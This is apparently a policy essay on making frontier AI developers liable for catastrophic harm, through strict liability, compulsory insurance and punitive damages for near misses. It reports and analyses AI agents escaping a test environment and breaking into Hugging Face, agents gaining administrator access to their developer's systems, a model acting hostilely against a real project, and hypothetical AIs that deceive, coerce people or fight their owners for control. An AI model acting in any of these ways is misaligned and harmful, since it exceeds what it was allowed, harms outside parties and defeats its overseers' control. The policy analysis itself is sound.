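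Defenders of strict liability can answer critics with an English case of 1880, in which sparks from a steam engine burned a haystack. The judge said that a machine that cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it does ought to be suppressed. Shavell and Weil prefer to keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit others.

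Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies would work, because they would not change how a developer wants its model to handle a particular request. If a user asks for code that could either test a company's defences or break through them, even a heavily subsidised developer is better off if the model refuses. To change this, the government would have to subsidise specific answers in specific circumstances, which seems impractical.

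Legislators could address part of the objection by applying strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leaving everything else to negligence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) similarly recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms, and possibly lighter rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

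Ramakrishnan thinks the line would be hard to draw. The ability to attack a power grid unaided looks abnormally dangerous, but it includes the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, which the grid's defenders also need. The objection is weaker for pathogen design, because few people have a good reason to do it and a developer could limit access to laboratories it had vetted.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave the people it is supposed to protect worse off, even if it made AI safer. They would be worse off if their cost of insuring against injury rose by more than the extra safety was worth. This could happen if developers bought expensive liability cover and passed the cost on to customers who already had health and life insurance. The argument applies less to the hospital patients than to the chatbot's subscribers,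 because the patients did not buy the chatbot and so would not pay its higher price.

### How compulsory insurance would work

Strict liability does little to restrain a developer that could not pay the damages for a catastrophe. If the law required companies to have insurance before training or releasing a frontier model, such a developer would still pay for the risk in advance, through its premium.

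A government agency would have to set the minimum cover, because a developer that cannot lose more than its assets has little reason to insure against larger losses. The agency could start with tests of, for example, whether a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon or can break into a power company's network unaided, and then estimate the worst plausible accident. At $10 million per life, a model that could plausibly kill 500 people would need $5 billion of cover. Before training there is no model to test, so the agency would have to base a provisional sum on the planned computing power or on earlier models, and revise it before release.

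The insurer would then set the premium. Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm illustrates the possible effect. Each figure in the table is the cost of a safety regime plus the premiums and damages the developer expects to pay. The calculation assumes strict liability, a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss, and an insurer that knows which regime the developer has adopted.

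| Safety regime | Risk that remains | No insurance | $10 billion of cover | $200 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $300 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | 1% | $60 million | $160 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | 0.5% | $75 million | $125 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | $205 million | $215 million | $400 million |

With $10 billion of cover, the developer moves from the basic regime to the advanced one, because it now pays for $15 billion of the harm, $10 billion through its premium and $5 billion from its own assets. With full cover, it chooses the comprehensive regime, which is also best for society. That choice requires more than $32.5 billion of cover.

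Lower premiums for careful developers would also answer another of Ramakrishnan's objections. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that good safety practices might protect the company in court. They can't make that argument under strict liability, but they could argue that good practices would lower the company's premiums.

All this assumes that the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it charged both the same, the developer in the table would save nothing on its premium by being careful, and would be back where it was under the basic regime. A fire insurer can check whether an office has sprinklers and knows from thousands of fires how much they help, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes.

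Capability tests could supply some of the missing information, but developers have reasons not to test thoroughly. Ramakrishnan warns that evidence that a company knew of a danger can expose it to punitive damages. Under compulsory insurance, the same evidence could also increase the cover it had to buy. Outsiders would therefore have to run the tests, or at least check them.

The insurance market may also be too small. The largest available policies, which Weil puts at $10 billion, would cover roughly 1,000 deaths, not 5,000. If the agency required $50 billion of cover, its rule would amount to a ban until insurers offered that much. Developers seem to have much less than $10 billion of cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower.

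Some insurers have moved to take AI out of ordinary policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers are more worried about a fault in a widely used model producing thousands of claims at once than about one large loss at one company. They can cope with the single loss, but they normally rely on most of their customers having no claim in a given year.

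AI may still be insurable despite the exclusions. Insurers also excluded cyberattacks from many general policies, then sold separate cover for them. Tran (2026) reports in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that major insurers are piloting policies for financial losses from chatbot errors. But such losses are much easier to insure than catastrophes, because it is usually clear who lost money and how much.

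### The nuclear model

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) proposes that frontier AI developers have strict, exclusive and capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences" and be required to insure against them. These are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They might be defined by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the involvement of weapons of mass destruction or critical infrastructure. The proposal resembles the arrangements for nuclear power, which also began with large risks that insurers had no experience of pricing.

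Under exclusive liability, victims could sue only the developer, not the cloud provider or the business that deployed the model. This would reduce litigation, and insurers would not face claims under several policies for the same accident. But other companies would have less reason to be careful. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university obtains a model's weights and negligently adapts it to diagnose rare diseases. Under negligence, a misdiagnosed patient would normally sue the university. If a similar mistake caused a critical occurrence, Trout's rule would make the original developer liable instead. Trout defends the rule by citing research that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that users can do less to prevent it as AI systems become more autonomous.

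Trout wants to cap liability because unlimited insurance cover would be unaffordable. The cap would be well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, so victims would still recover more than they could from an uninsured company with unlimited liability. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make companies do less with AI without making them any more careful, but gives no evidence for that threshold.

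The American model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 until 2065. It provides money in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Current sum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all the large reactors, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion from about 95 reactors |
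| Anything more | Nobody automatically; Congress decides what to do | No fixed sum |

Apart from a 5% surcharge for legal costs, each owner pays at most about $25 million per reactor a year toward its share of the pool, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for all the money.

The Act differs from Trout's proposal in some ways. Victims can sue companies other than the plant's operator, but the operator's cover pays the damages no matter which company is liable. Liability becomes close to strict only in an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", when companies must give up several defences, including that they took reasonable care. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not qualify, because too little radiation escaped. Trout's rules would probably apply to a similar AI event, since they include events that could easily have become catastrophes.

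Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, and no American accident has ever drawn on the industry pool, so the system has never had to pay for a catastrophe. Its total of just over $16 billion is also about a twelfth of the $200 billion that Trout has in mind for AI. Raising that sum from a pool would be hard with so few frontier companies, since five would have to contribute $40 billion each.

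### When insurers reduce risk

Trout also expects insurers to make AI safer. The developers that grow fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a compulsory premium would make them pay according to an insurer's estimate instead. Insurers could also inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on liability cover for nuclear plants, sends specialised engineers to inspect them and makes recommendations to the owners.

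Insurance can also make companies less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to improve safety outweigh moral hazard. Those efforts can achieve the most where uninsured companies take far too little care. Companies are more likely to be that careless about catastrophes that hurt outsiders than about minor accidents that hurt their own customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

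In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout thinks insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI, because companies are racing for market share, safety research also benefits their competitors, and many founders are overconfident. But Trout does not expect the market to achieve this without a legal requirement, and thinks a badly designed requirement could waste the opportunity.

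Trout's preferred law would apply to a few major developers, and only to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage these developers to use a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A monopoly has an advantage because no competitor would share the benefits of the safety research it pays for. The law would also forbid pure captives, which are insurers that cover only the developer that owns them. A captive's money comes from the developer, so it would add little to what victims could collect.

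A mutual might be reluctant to discipline the companies that own it. Trout's 2024 paper gives a counterexample from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. When one company ignored the Institute's warnings, the Institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the Institute could rely on a strong regulator that might step in, and Trout does not claim that insurance could replace regulation. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, though the company did not fund the 2025 study.

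### Losses above the cover

Another proposal from 2025, Benjamin Gil Friedman's "shared residual liability", would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible company could not pay (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). If a company worth $50 billion caused $200 billion in harm, the others would owe the remaining $150 billion. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims of customers whose own insurer has failed.

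The company that caused the disaster would lose no more than it does now, so the proposal makes AI safer only if the other companies can find out what it is doing and stop it. They would have a strong financial reason to try, but they would need access to a competitor's secrets, and competition law might limit how closely they could cooperate. A large enough disaster could also bankrupt all of them; Oxford Law Blogs cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

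*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover losses that no private insurer could, and charge developers a compulsory fee based on the risk. Because developers would pay the fee before any accident, it could deter them even from taking risks that might leave nobody to sue.

The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including some who work for the developers. Developers would be tempted to give low estimates, so Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and earns more if their own answer proves more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, answering honestly is the best strategy.

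Even honest experts can disagree widely about the risk, and the fee depends on their estimates. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $16 trillion in harm, the appropriate annual fee is $1.6 billion. If the chance is 1 in 100, the fee is $160 billion, which would put most developers out of business. Tran questions whether governments should use public money to back private AI companies at all, since AI does not clearly provide a public good as vaccination does. A correctly priced fee would address much of that concern, but if the experts' estimates were too low, taxpayers would subsidise the risk.

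## Punitive damages for near misses

Punitive damages for near misses would charge developers for catastrophic risk after something has gone slightly wrong, whereas Trout's fee would charge them in advance. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, gave the example of an air force that accidentally drops a nuclear bomb on a farm. Five of the bomb's six safeguards fail, but the sixth holds, so the bomb only damages some crops. Compensatory damages would cover the crops, and punitive damages could also make the air force pay for the risk of a nuclear explosion.

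The argument for applying this idea to AI developers runs as follows:

1. If a catastrophe costs more than the developer and its insurers can pay, no lawsuit can recover the full sum, so compensatory damages deter too little.
2. A system that could cause such a catastrophe is more likely to cause limited harm, and for the same reasons. A model that deceives its operators, for example, might do so to commit a small fraud or to escape human control.
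3. If developers must pay for the unrealised risk whenever limited harm exposes it, they will expect to pay for all the risk they create, and will take more care.

The judgment-proof problem makes it fairly clear that compensatory damages are not enough. It is much less certain that near misses and catastrophes have the same causes, or that near misses are common enough for developers to expect to pay damages for them.

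### Making up for the chance of escape

Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose a factory secretly dumps waste, does $1 million of harm each time, and has a 1 in 4 chance of getting caught. If it pays only for the harm, it expects to pay $250,000 each time, so it won't spend $400,000 to treat the waste instead. If it pays $4 million when caught, it expects to pay $1 million, so it treats the waste. In general, if *h* is the harm and *q* is the chance of being held liable, total damages should be *h/q*.

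This calculation does not work for an uninsurable catastrophe, because the chance of collecting the full damages is zero and a larger award would not change that. The money has to be collected in other cases, where the developer can pay, and near misses are the obvious candidates.

Polinsky and Shavell were more sceptical about using punitive damages to punish companies, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the guilty employees. That matters less here because the aim is to deter, and shareholders who expect to pay for a near miss have a reason to appoint careful managers.

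### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a formula for punitive damages in near misses in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, its goals change radically, and its owners notice nothing until it can resist them, after which it kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. Because many things have to go wrong in the full scenario, Hanson expects many more cases in which only some of them do. For example, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control but be unable to do much damage.

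Hanson would hold developers strictly liable, require insurance, and set damages as follows:

*D = (M + H) × F^N*

*D* is the sum the developer owes and *H* is the harm to the victims. Legislators would choose *M*, a sum above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one. *N* is the number of these conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
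- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property that did not belong to its owners.

Each extra condition multiplies the damages by *F*. The table shows the result if the victims lose $10 million, *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3.

| Conditions met (*N*) | Damages (*D*) | Extra damages per dollar of harm |
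|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million | $0.10 |
| 2 | $99 million | $8.90 |
| 4 | $891 million | $88 |
| 8 | About $72 billion | About $7,200 |

Because *M* is above zero, even a trivial injury can be expensive. If the victims had lost only $1,000 and four conditions applied, the developer would owe about $81 million. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, told Hanson that the scheme might help if it were enforced worldwide.

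Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would limit that discretion much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. For example, a model that writes some of the code for its successor is arguably improving itself, and if *F* is 3, a court that counted this as self-improvement would triple the damages. Weil also sees no good reason to give every condition the same weight.

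Another weakness is that the damages depend on luck. If two developers ran the same risk, but one developer's system injured one person before engineers stopped it and the other's injured 50, the second developer would owe far more. The formula includes neither the probability of a catastrophe nor its likely size.

### Weil's formula

Weil starts from the risk itself. Under Weil's proposal, developers would expect to pay, in compensatory and punitive damages together, roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The formula for one claimant's punitive damages, *S*, appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

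*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *N* is the expected harm from outcomes too large for anyone to collect damages. It is a sum of money, whereas Hanson's *N* is a count of conditions.
- *CP* is the claimant's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total harm the system was expected to do in cases where victims could collect damages.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the claimant's injury, which measures how far preventing such injuries would also prevent catastrophes. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
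- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the harms for which victims could collect damages.

In the AXRP interview, Weil imagined a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life and with 8 billion people alive, *N* works out as follows:

- A million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, and 1 in 10,000 of that is $1 billion.
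- Extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion.
- *N* is therefore $81 billion, without counting any future generations.

If the developer could expect ten lawsuits over equally large injuries with the same elasticity, each claimant's punitive damages would be $8.1 billion. For a claimant who lost $10 million, that is 810 times the loss.

Damages this large could change a developer's decision. Weil gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a 1 in a million chance of destroying the world. The company expects to gain $50 billion, so it goes ahead, although the expected harm is $80 billion. If it expected to pay that $80 billion in punitive damages, releasing the system would no longer be worthwhile.

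The elasticity term concentrates punitive damages on the most worrying cases. Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The system might have done no further harm because its only goal was to finish the trial, but its developer could not have been sure beforehand that the failure would be so mild.

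Suppose five of the ten claimants are patients whom the system deceived, and the other five fell ill because it misread a dosage table. Preventing deception would reduce the risk of catastrophe much more than preventing misreadings, so the elasticity might be 1 for the deceived patients and 0.2 for the others, with an average of 0.6. Each deceived patient would then receive $13.5 billion in punitive damages and each of the others $2.7 billion, which still adds up to $81 billion.

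Under this formula, the developer would gain little by fixing only the misreadings. It would face fewer claims, but *N* would barely change, and the remaining claimants would share almost the same total. Making the system less likely to cause a catastrophe would reduce the total even if the number of minor injuries stayed the same.

The developer still has to be able to pay. A company worth $50 billion could not pay $81 billion. It could pay damages for an extinction risk of at most about 1 in 1.6 million, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay for a risk of about 1 in 80,000. Once the damages exceed the company's worth, making the system more dangerous would not increase what the company pays, as with compensatory damages. Weil acknowledges that the award would be too large to collect if the chance of catastrophe were as high as 50%, but the problem begins at much lower probabilities.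 The proposal therefore works best for very rich companies whose systems are already fairly safe.

It would also be strange to give billions of dollars to someone who lost $10 million. Weil suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund, and Hanson added in 2024 that most of the extra money should be spread much more widely than among the victims. But a fund would give both sides a reason to settle before judgment, which would leave the fund with nothing. If half of an $8.1 billion award went to the fund, the claimant would receive $4.05 billion, so both sides would be better off settling for $6 billion. Legislators could prevent this by giving the fund a share of settlements too.

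### What American courts could award now

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) identifies two obstacles to punitive damages for near misses. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing the sum on a risk that never materialised. The Second Restatement of Torts refers to an evil motive or reckless indifference to the rights of others. Weil describes recklessness as behaviour that even a normal unreasonable person would avoid. A developer that ran the usual tests before releasing a model with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction would probably not meet this standard, however large the expected harm.

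Ramakrishnan thinks developers are more exposed than this suggests. In Ramakrishnan's view, a developer that defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the risk would invite punitive damages, because it would be admitting that it knew of the danger. This could help the victims of a developer that ignored clear warnings, but it would not produce the charge Weil wants, which would apply to careful developers too.

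The Supreme Court has also limited the size of awards, because due process forbids grossly excessive ones. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it rejected $2 million in punitive damages for a man whose new car was worth $4,000 less because it had been secretly repainted. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards would be valid if punitive damages were significantly more than nine times compensatory damages, though a higher ratio might be acceptable when an especially egregious act caused only a small loss.

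In Hanson's scheme, a case that meets two conditions falls just within this guideline, and one that meets four is far outside it. In Weil's example, a ratio of nine would allow $90 million for each claimant and $900 million for all ten, about 1% of the $81 billion.

The Court has sometimes considered unrealised harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said that only potential harm to the claimant counts, and that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. The possible death of Weil's claimant in a catastrophe would add at most $10 million in potential harm, so almost all of the $8.1 billion would be for the possible deaths of other people.

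Sharkey's *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (2013) finds that the Court has almost entirely rejected economic deterrence as a reason for punitive damages and has increasingly emphasised retribution. States still have some freedom to adopt deterrence as a goal. Weil thinks a state law that announced the new damages in advance might satisfy the Court's concern that companies should have fair notice of a penalty. Notice seems less likely to overcome the objection in *Philip Morris*.

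Weil does not expect judges to make these changes, since they did not adopt Polinsky and Shavell's simpler rule either. Legislators could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. They might also have to change the law on wrongful death. In almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can sue for what the dead person lost. Taken literally, this would make the damages for a quick and painless human extinction zero, because it would leave no bereaved relatives.

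### Two incidents from July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to a complaint by California's attorney general, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days (described in Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI found out days later, when Hugging Face told it.

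The known harm was limited. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data.

Two lawsuits followed. In September, a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to prohibit OpenAI from knowingly causing such intrusions (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In November, California also sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the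 Hugging Face hack*).

California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If the court counted one violation per incident for each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties for 80 incidents would be $400,000. They could be much higher if the court counted a violation for every user OpenAI allegedly misled. The penalties would not depend on how much worse the incidents could have been in either case.

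Suppose instead that Hugging Face sued for $1 million, a hypothetical figure for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. It could not easily use products liability, which Ramakrishnan says does not cover models that escape during a company's own testing. Negligence would apply, but courts might hesitate to compensate a purely financial loss.

If Hugging Face won, the damages under Hanson's formula would depend on how many of his conditions applied. At least three seem to apply, because the systems acted as agents, could do a wide range of tasks and took things that did not belong to their owner. The parties would probably dispute three more: whether the agents deceived people, whether they fought for control, and whether OpenAI monitored them negligently. With *M* at $1 million and *F* at 3, OpenAI would owe $54 million if three conditions applied and about $1.5 billion if all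 six did.

Under Weil's formula, the elasticity would probably be high, because better isolation and monitoring would also help prevent a more dangerous escape. The dispute would be about *N*, and OpenAI could argue that agents trying to cheat on a test were never likely to cause a catastrophe. Weil accepts that a developer would have risked much less if it could show good reason to be confident that its system's goals were narrow, but doubts that developers could usually show this. Earlier losses of control would weaken OpenAI's case and might also help Hugging Face prove recklessness under existing law.

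The other incident happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. An Anthropic model took hostile action against a real software project outside the test. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

This may have been as good a warning as the intrusion at Hugging Face, but there may be nothing to sue over. Negligence law requires an injury, and if *CP* is zero in Weil's formula, the punitive damages are also zero. If one volunteer on the project had lost $500 of paid work while dealing with the problem, that loss could be the only compensable harm. *CP/CT* would then be 1, and the volunteer's punitive damages would equal *N*, which might be billions of dollars. It would also be unclear whether to sue Anthropic or the institute. Weil doubts that liability makes government bodies much more careful, because the public pays the damages.

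Some of the most worrying near misses may hurt only the developer. In another incident Stanciuc describes, agents gained administrator access to key OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords. A model that could take over the systems meant to control it would be a serious danger to everyone, but if engineers stopped it in time, nobody outside the company would have a claim.

Regulators can penalize companies before anyone is harmed. According to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, a bill introduced in Congress would require companies to report losses of control, with fines of up to $20 million a day for violations. Such fines could apply to incidents that harm nobody, although they would penalize companies for breaking the rules rather than charge them for the catastrophic risk they create.

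### Hiding the warning signs

If near misses cost billions of dollars, developers will try to avoid them, but they could do so without making catastrophe less likely. For example, they might train a model not to commit small frauds that would still try to seize control if it had a good chance of success. Weil acknowledges this danger and relies on the elasticity term to reduce it. A developer that prevented half of the frauds would save little, because the remaining victims would share the same *N*. The formula is weakest against developers that prevent every compensable injury, because they would pay nothing even if *N* had not changed.

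Companies could also hide near misses or avoid looking for them. Existing liability gives them a reason not to test thoroughly, and punitive damages for unrealised risk would strengthen that reason, because an internal report that a model nearly caused a disaster would support a much larger award. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control, although it was not facing damages of this kind.

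Suppose a near miss would cost a developer $8.1 billion if it came to light, and a developer that kept quiet had a 1 in 4 chance of discovery. Keeping quiet would then cost about $2 billion on average. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, a court would have to quadruple the damages for a concealed near miss to $32.4 billion to remove the advantage. The developer might not be able to pay that much, so a large discount for developers that report promptly could work better.

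Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose harm, or that do not employ credible independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers of a company without such investigators could be personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability could fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant, and so also wants independent experts or officials to have legal power to check that developers are investigating their risks. Their findings would also be useful in near-miss lawsuits.

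A developer will find it harder to conceal an incident if the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did. Incidents that stay inside the company are the easiest to hide, but they may have no outside victim who could sue. The developer would then have less reason to hide them from a regulator, provided that its report could not be used against it in later cases.

### Asking juries to estimate tiny probabilities

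Juries would have to estimate *N*, and experts disagree enormously about the risk from AI. Weil suggests that evaluators begin by listing ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If a model had a 1 in 100 chance of being able to escape and resist shutdown permanently, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying if it could, the combined chance would be 1 in a million. If the result would be extinction, this pathway would add $80 billion to *N*. The total would be a minimum, because the evaluators might have missed some pathways.

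The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or released the system. The near miss makes it more likely that the system was dangerous all along, but less likely that it will ever cause a catastrophe, since the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil says evaluators should not revise their probabilities in response to the accident, but can use it to decide which pathways to examine. In the AXRP interview, Weil gave the accident slightly more weight, saying that the way a system failed could reveal what its developer should have known.

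Weil expects each side to call its own experts, as in other cases where juries put a dollar value on something hard to measure, such as pain. Individual juries could make large mistakes without spoiling the incentive, as long as they were right on average, because a developer decides whether to take a risk before it knows which jury it will get.

Juries will have trouble being right on average when their estimates of the risk differ by factors of ten. Suppose the true risk of extinction is 1 in 10 million, so *N* should be $8 billion. If half of juries overestimate the risk tenfold and award $80 billion, and the other half underestimate it tenfold and award $0.8 billion, the average award is about $40 billion, or five times the right sum. The overestimates cause most of the error and might lead developers to abandon useful systems.

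Evidence on existing punitive damages is discouraging. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures in states that allowed punitive damages and states that did not. It found no evidence of a significant deterrent effect, and described the penalties as random. This is only indirect evidence about Weil's proposal. Many large companies sell in every state and may take the same precautions everywhere, which would hide an effect. A formula might also make awards more predictable than those juries have set without one, but only if experts agreed much more closely on *N*.

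Weil replies that regulators would need even more knowledge, because they would also have to know which precautions work. A carbon tax can charge everyone the same rate because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but a uniform tax would not suit AI development, because two equally large models can pose very different risks. Weil would rather judge a system after it has failed, when its dangers are easier to see. That advantage is limited, because the jury must still work out how dangerous the system looked beforehand.

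Legislators could make the jury's task easier by writing a simpler formula into law. Weil would welcome one that tracked the risk well and used quantities juries could estimate, but does not think anyone knows how to write one yet.

### Catastrophes without near misses

Some systems might behave well until they cause a catastrophe. Filan suggested that an AI system might be capable enough to do terrible things and get away with them, so that nobody would ever sue over a lesser failure. Weil thinks such systems could still make failed attempts. A system with dangerous goals might expect its developer to retrain it to change those goals, and so act early despite a high chance of failure. Even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different version might have given one, and a developer that did not know which version it had built would have a reason to be careful.

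The proposal can work without many lawsuits. If the law is clear in advance, developers might take enough care to prevent every near miss, and nobody would pay damages. Only legislation could make the law clear in advance, because courts announce rules by deciding cases. If AI advanced very quickly, early cases might not reach judgment in time.

But punitive damages for near misses work only if developers believe near misses are likely, and the less likely they are, the larger the damages must be. Suppose the system with $81 billion of uninsurable risk has only a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, in which one person would lose $10 million. If the court would award $81 billion after a near miss, the developer's expected payment would be only $8.1 billion. The court would have to award $810 billion to charge the developer for the whole risk.

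Weil's definition of *CT* as expected harm leads to this higher figure. A 1 in 10 chance of a $10 million loss is an expected loss of $1 million, so *CP/CT* is 10. Weil also suggests estimating *CT* from the harm the system actually did, which would make the ratio 1 and leave the award at $81 billion. Neither award solves the problem, because the smaller one deters too little and very few companies could pay the larger one.

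Compulsory insurance might help with developers that wrongly expect no near misses. But some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurers to cover punitive damages, so legislators there would also have to change that rule. If near misses are rare, insurers will expect few claims and charge little for the coverage.

Weil accepts that the proposal would work poorly for risks that rarely produce near misses, and that those risks would need other policies. Trout's fee is one option, but experts would have to estimate the risk without even a small failure to learn from.

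## Whether the scholarship was too immature

Most of the detailed proposals for making developers pay date from 2024 or later, after governments issued the 2023 measures. One explanation for why those measures left out liability is that governments in a hurry adopt ideas somebody has already worked out, and by late 2023 nobody had worked out how to make developers pay for AI harm too large to insure.

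Whether anyone had worked out how to impose liability for catastrophic AI harms depends on how finished a proposal has to be. It could be a slogan that developers should answer for harm, an outline of who should pay, for which harm and under what rule, or a text that a legislator could introduce as a bill. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a text of the last kind, a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It begins with an enacting clause and leaves a blank for the name of the state.

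### What lawyers had written before 2023

Lawyers had been writing about AI accidents for years, and *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes a "rich existing literature" on applying ordinary liability to AI. Many scholars favoured strict liability, arguing that developers can foresee and prevent harm more easily than anyone else and that victims would struggle to prove fault. But much of this work concerned particular uses of AI, such as driverless cars and trading algorithms. Arbel and colleagues thought legal scholars had offered little on how to regulate AI as a technology, including its risks to society as a whole, and had left that discussion to companies and computer scientists. A legislator in 2023 could therefore find far more on liability for driverless car accidents than on liability for a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

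*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Matthew Scherer, 2016), an early American contribution, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems it considered safe. People injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while those injured by an uncertified one could rely on strict liability and collect the full sum from any company that had helped develop, distribute, sell or operate it. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would have a strong financial reason to seek approval.

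Scherer also considered defendants that could not pay. If every company behind a certified system was insolvent, a victim who won in court could claim the shortfall from a fund run by the agency. The money would come from the agency's fees or Congress. This would work for a small firm that injured a few people. But if a certified model caused $200 billion in harm and its developer was worth $50 billion, the fund would owe $150 billion. The agency was supposed to keep enough money for the claims it anticipated, which it could hardly do for a kind of disaster that had never happened. Victims of uncertified systems, which would probably be more dangerous, could not use the fund.

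Scherer offered this plan as the start of a conversation, not as a complete blueprint, and left the definition of AI to the agency. Scherer thought the government might need something stricter, like the approval system for new drugs, if AI posed a catastrophic risk. The article therefore outlines liability for ordinary accidents and suggests regulation for catastrophes.

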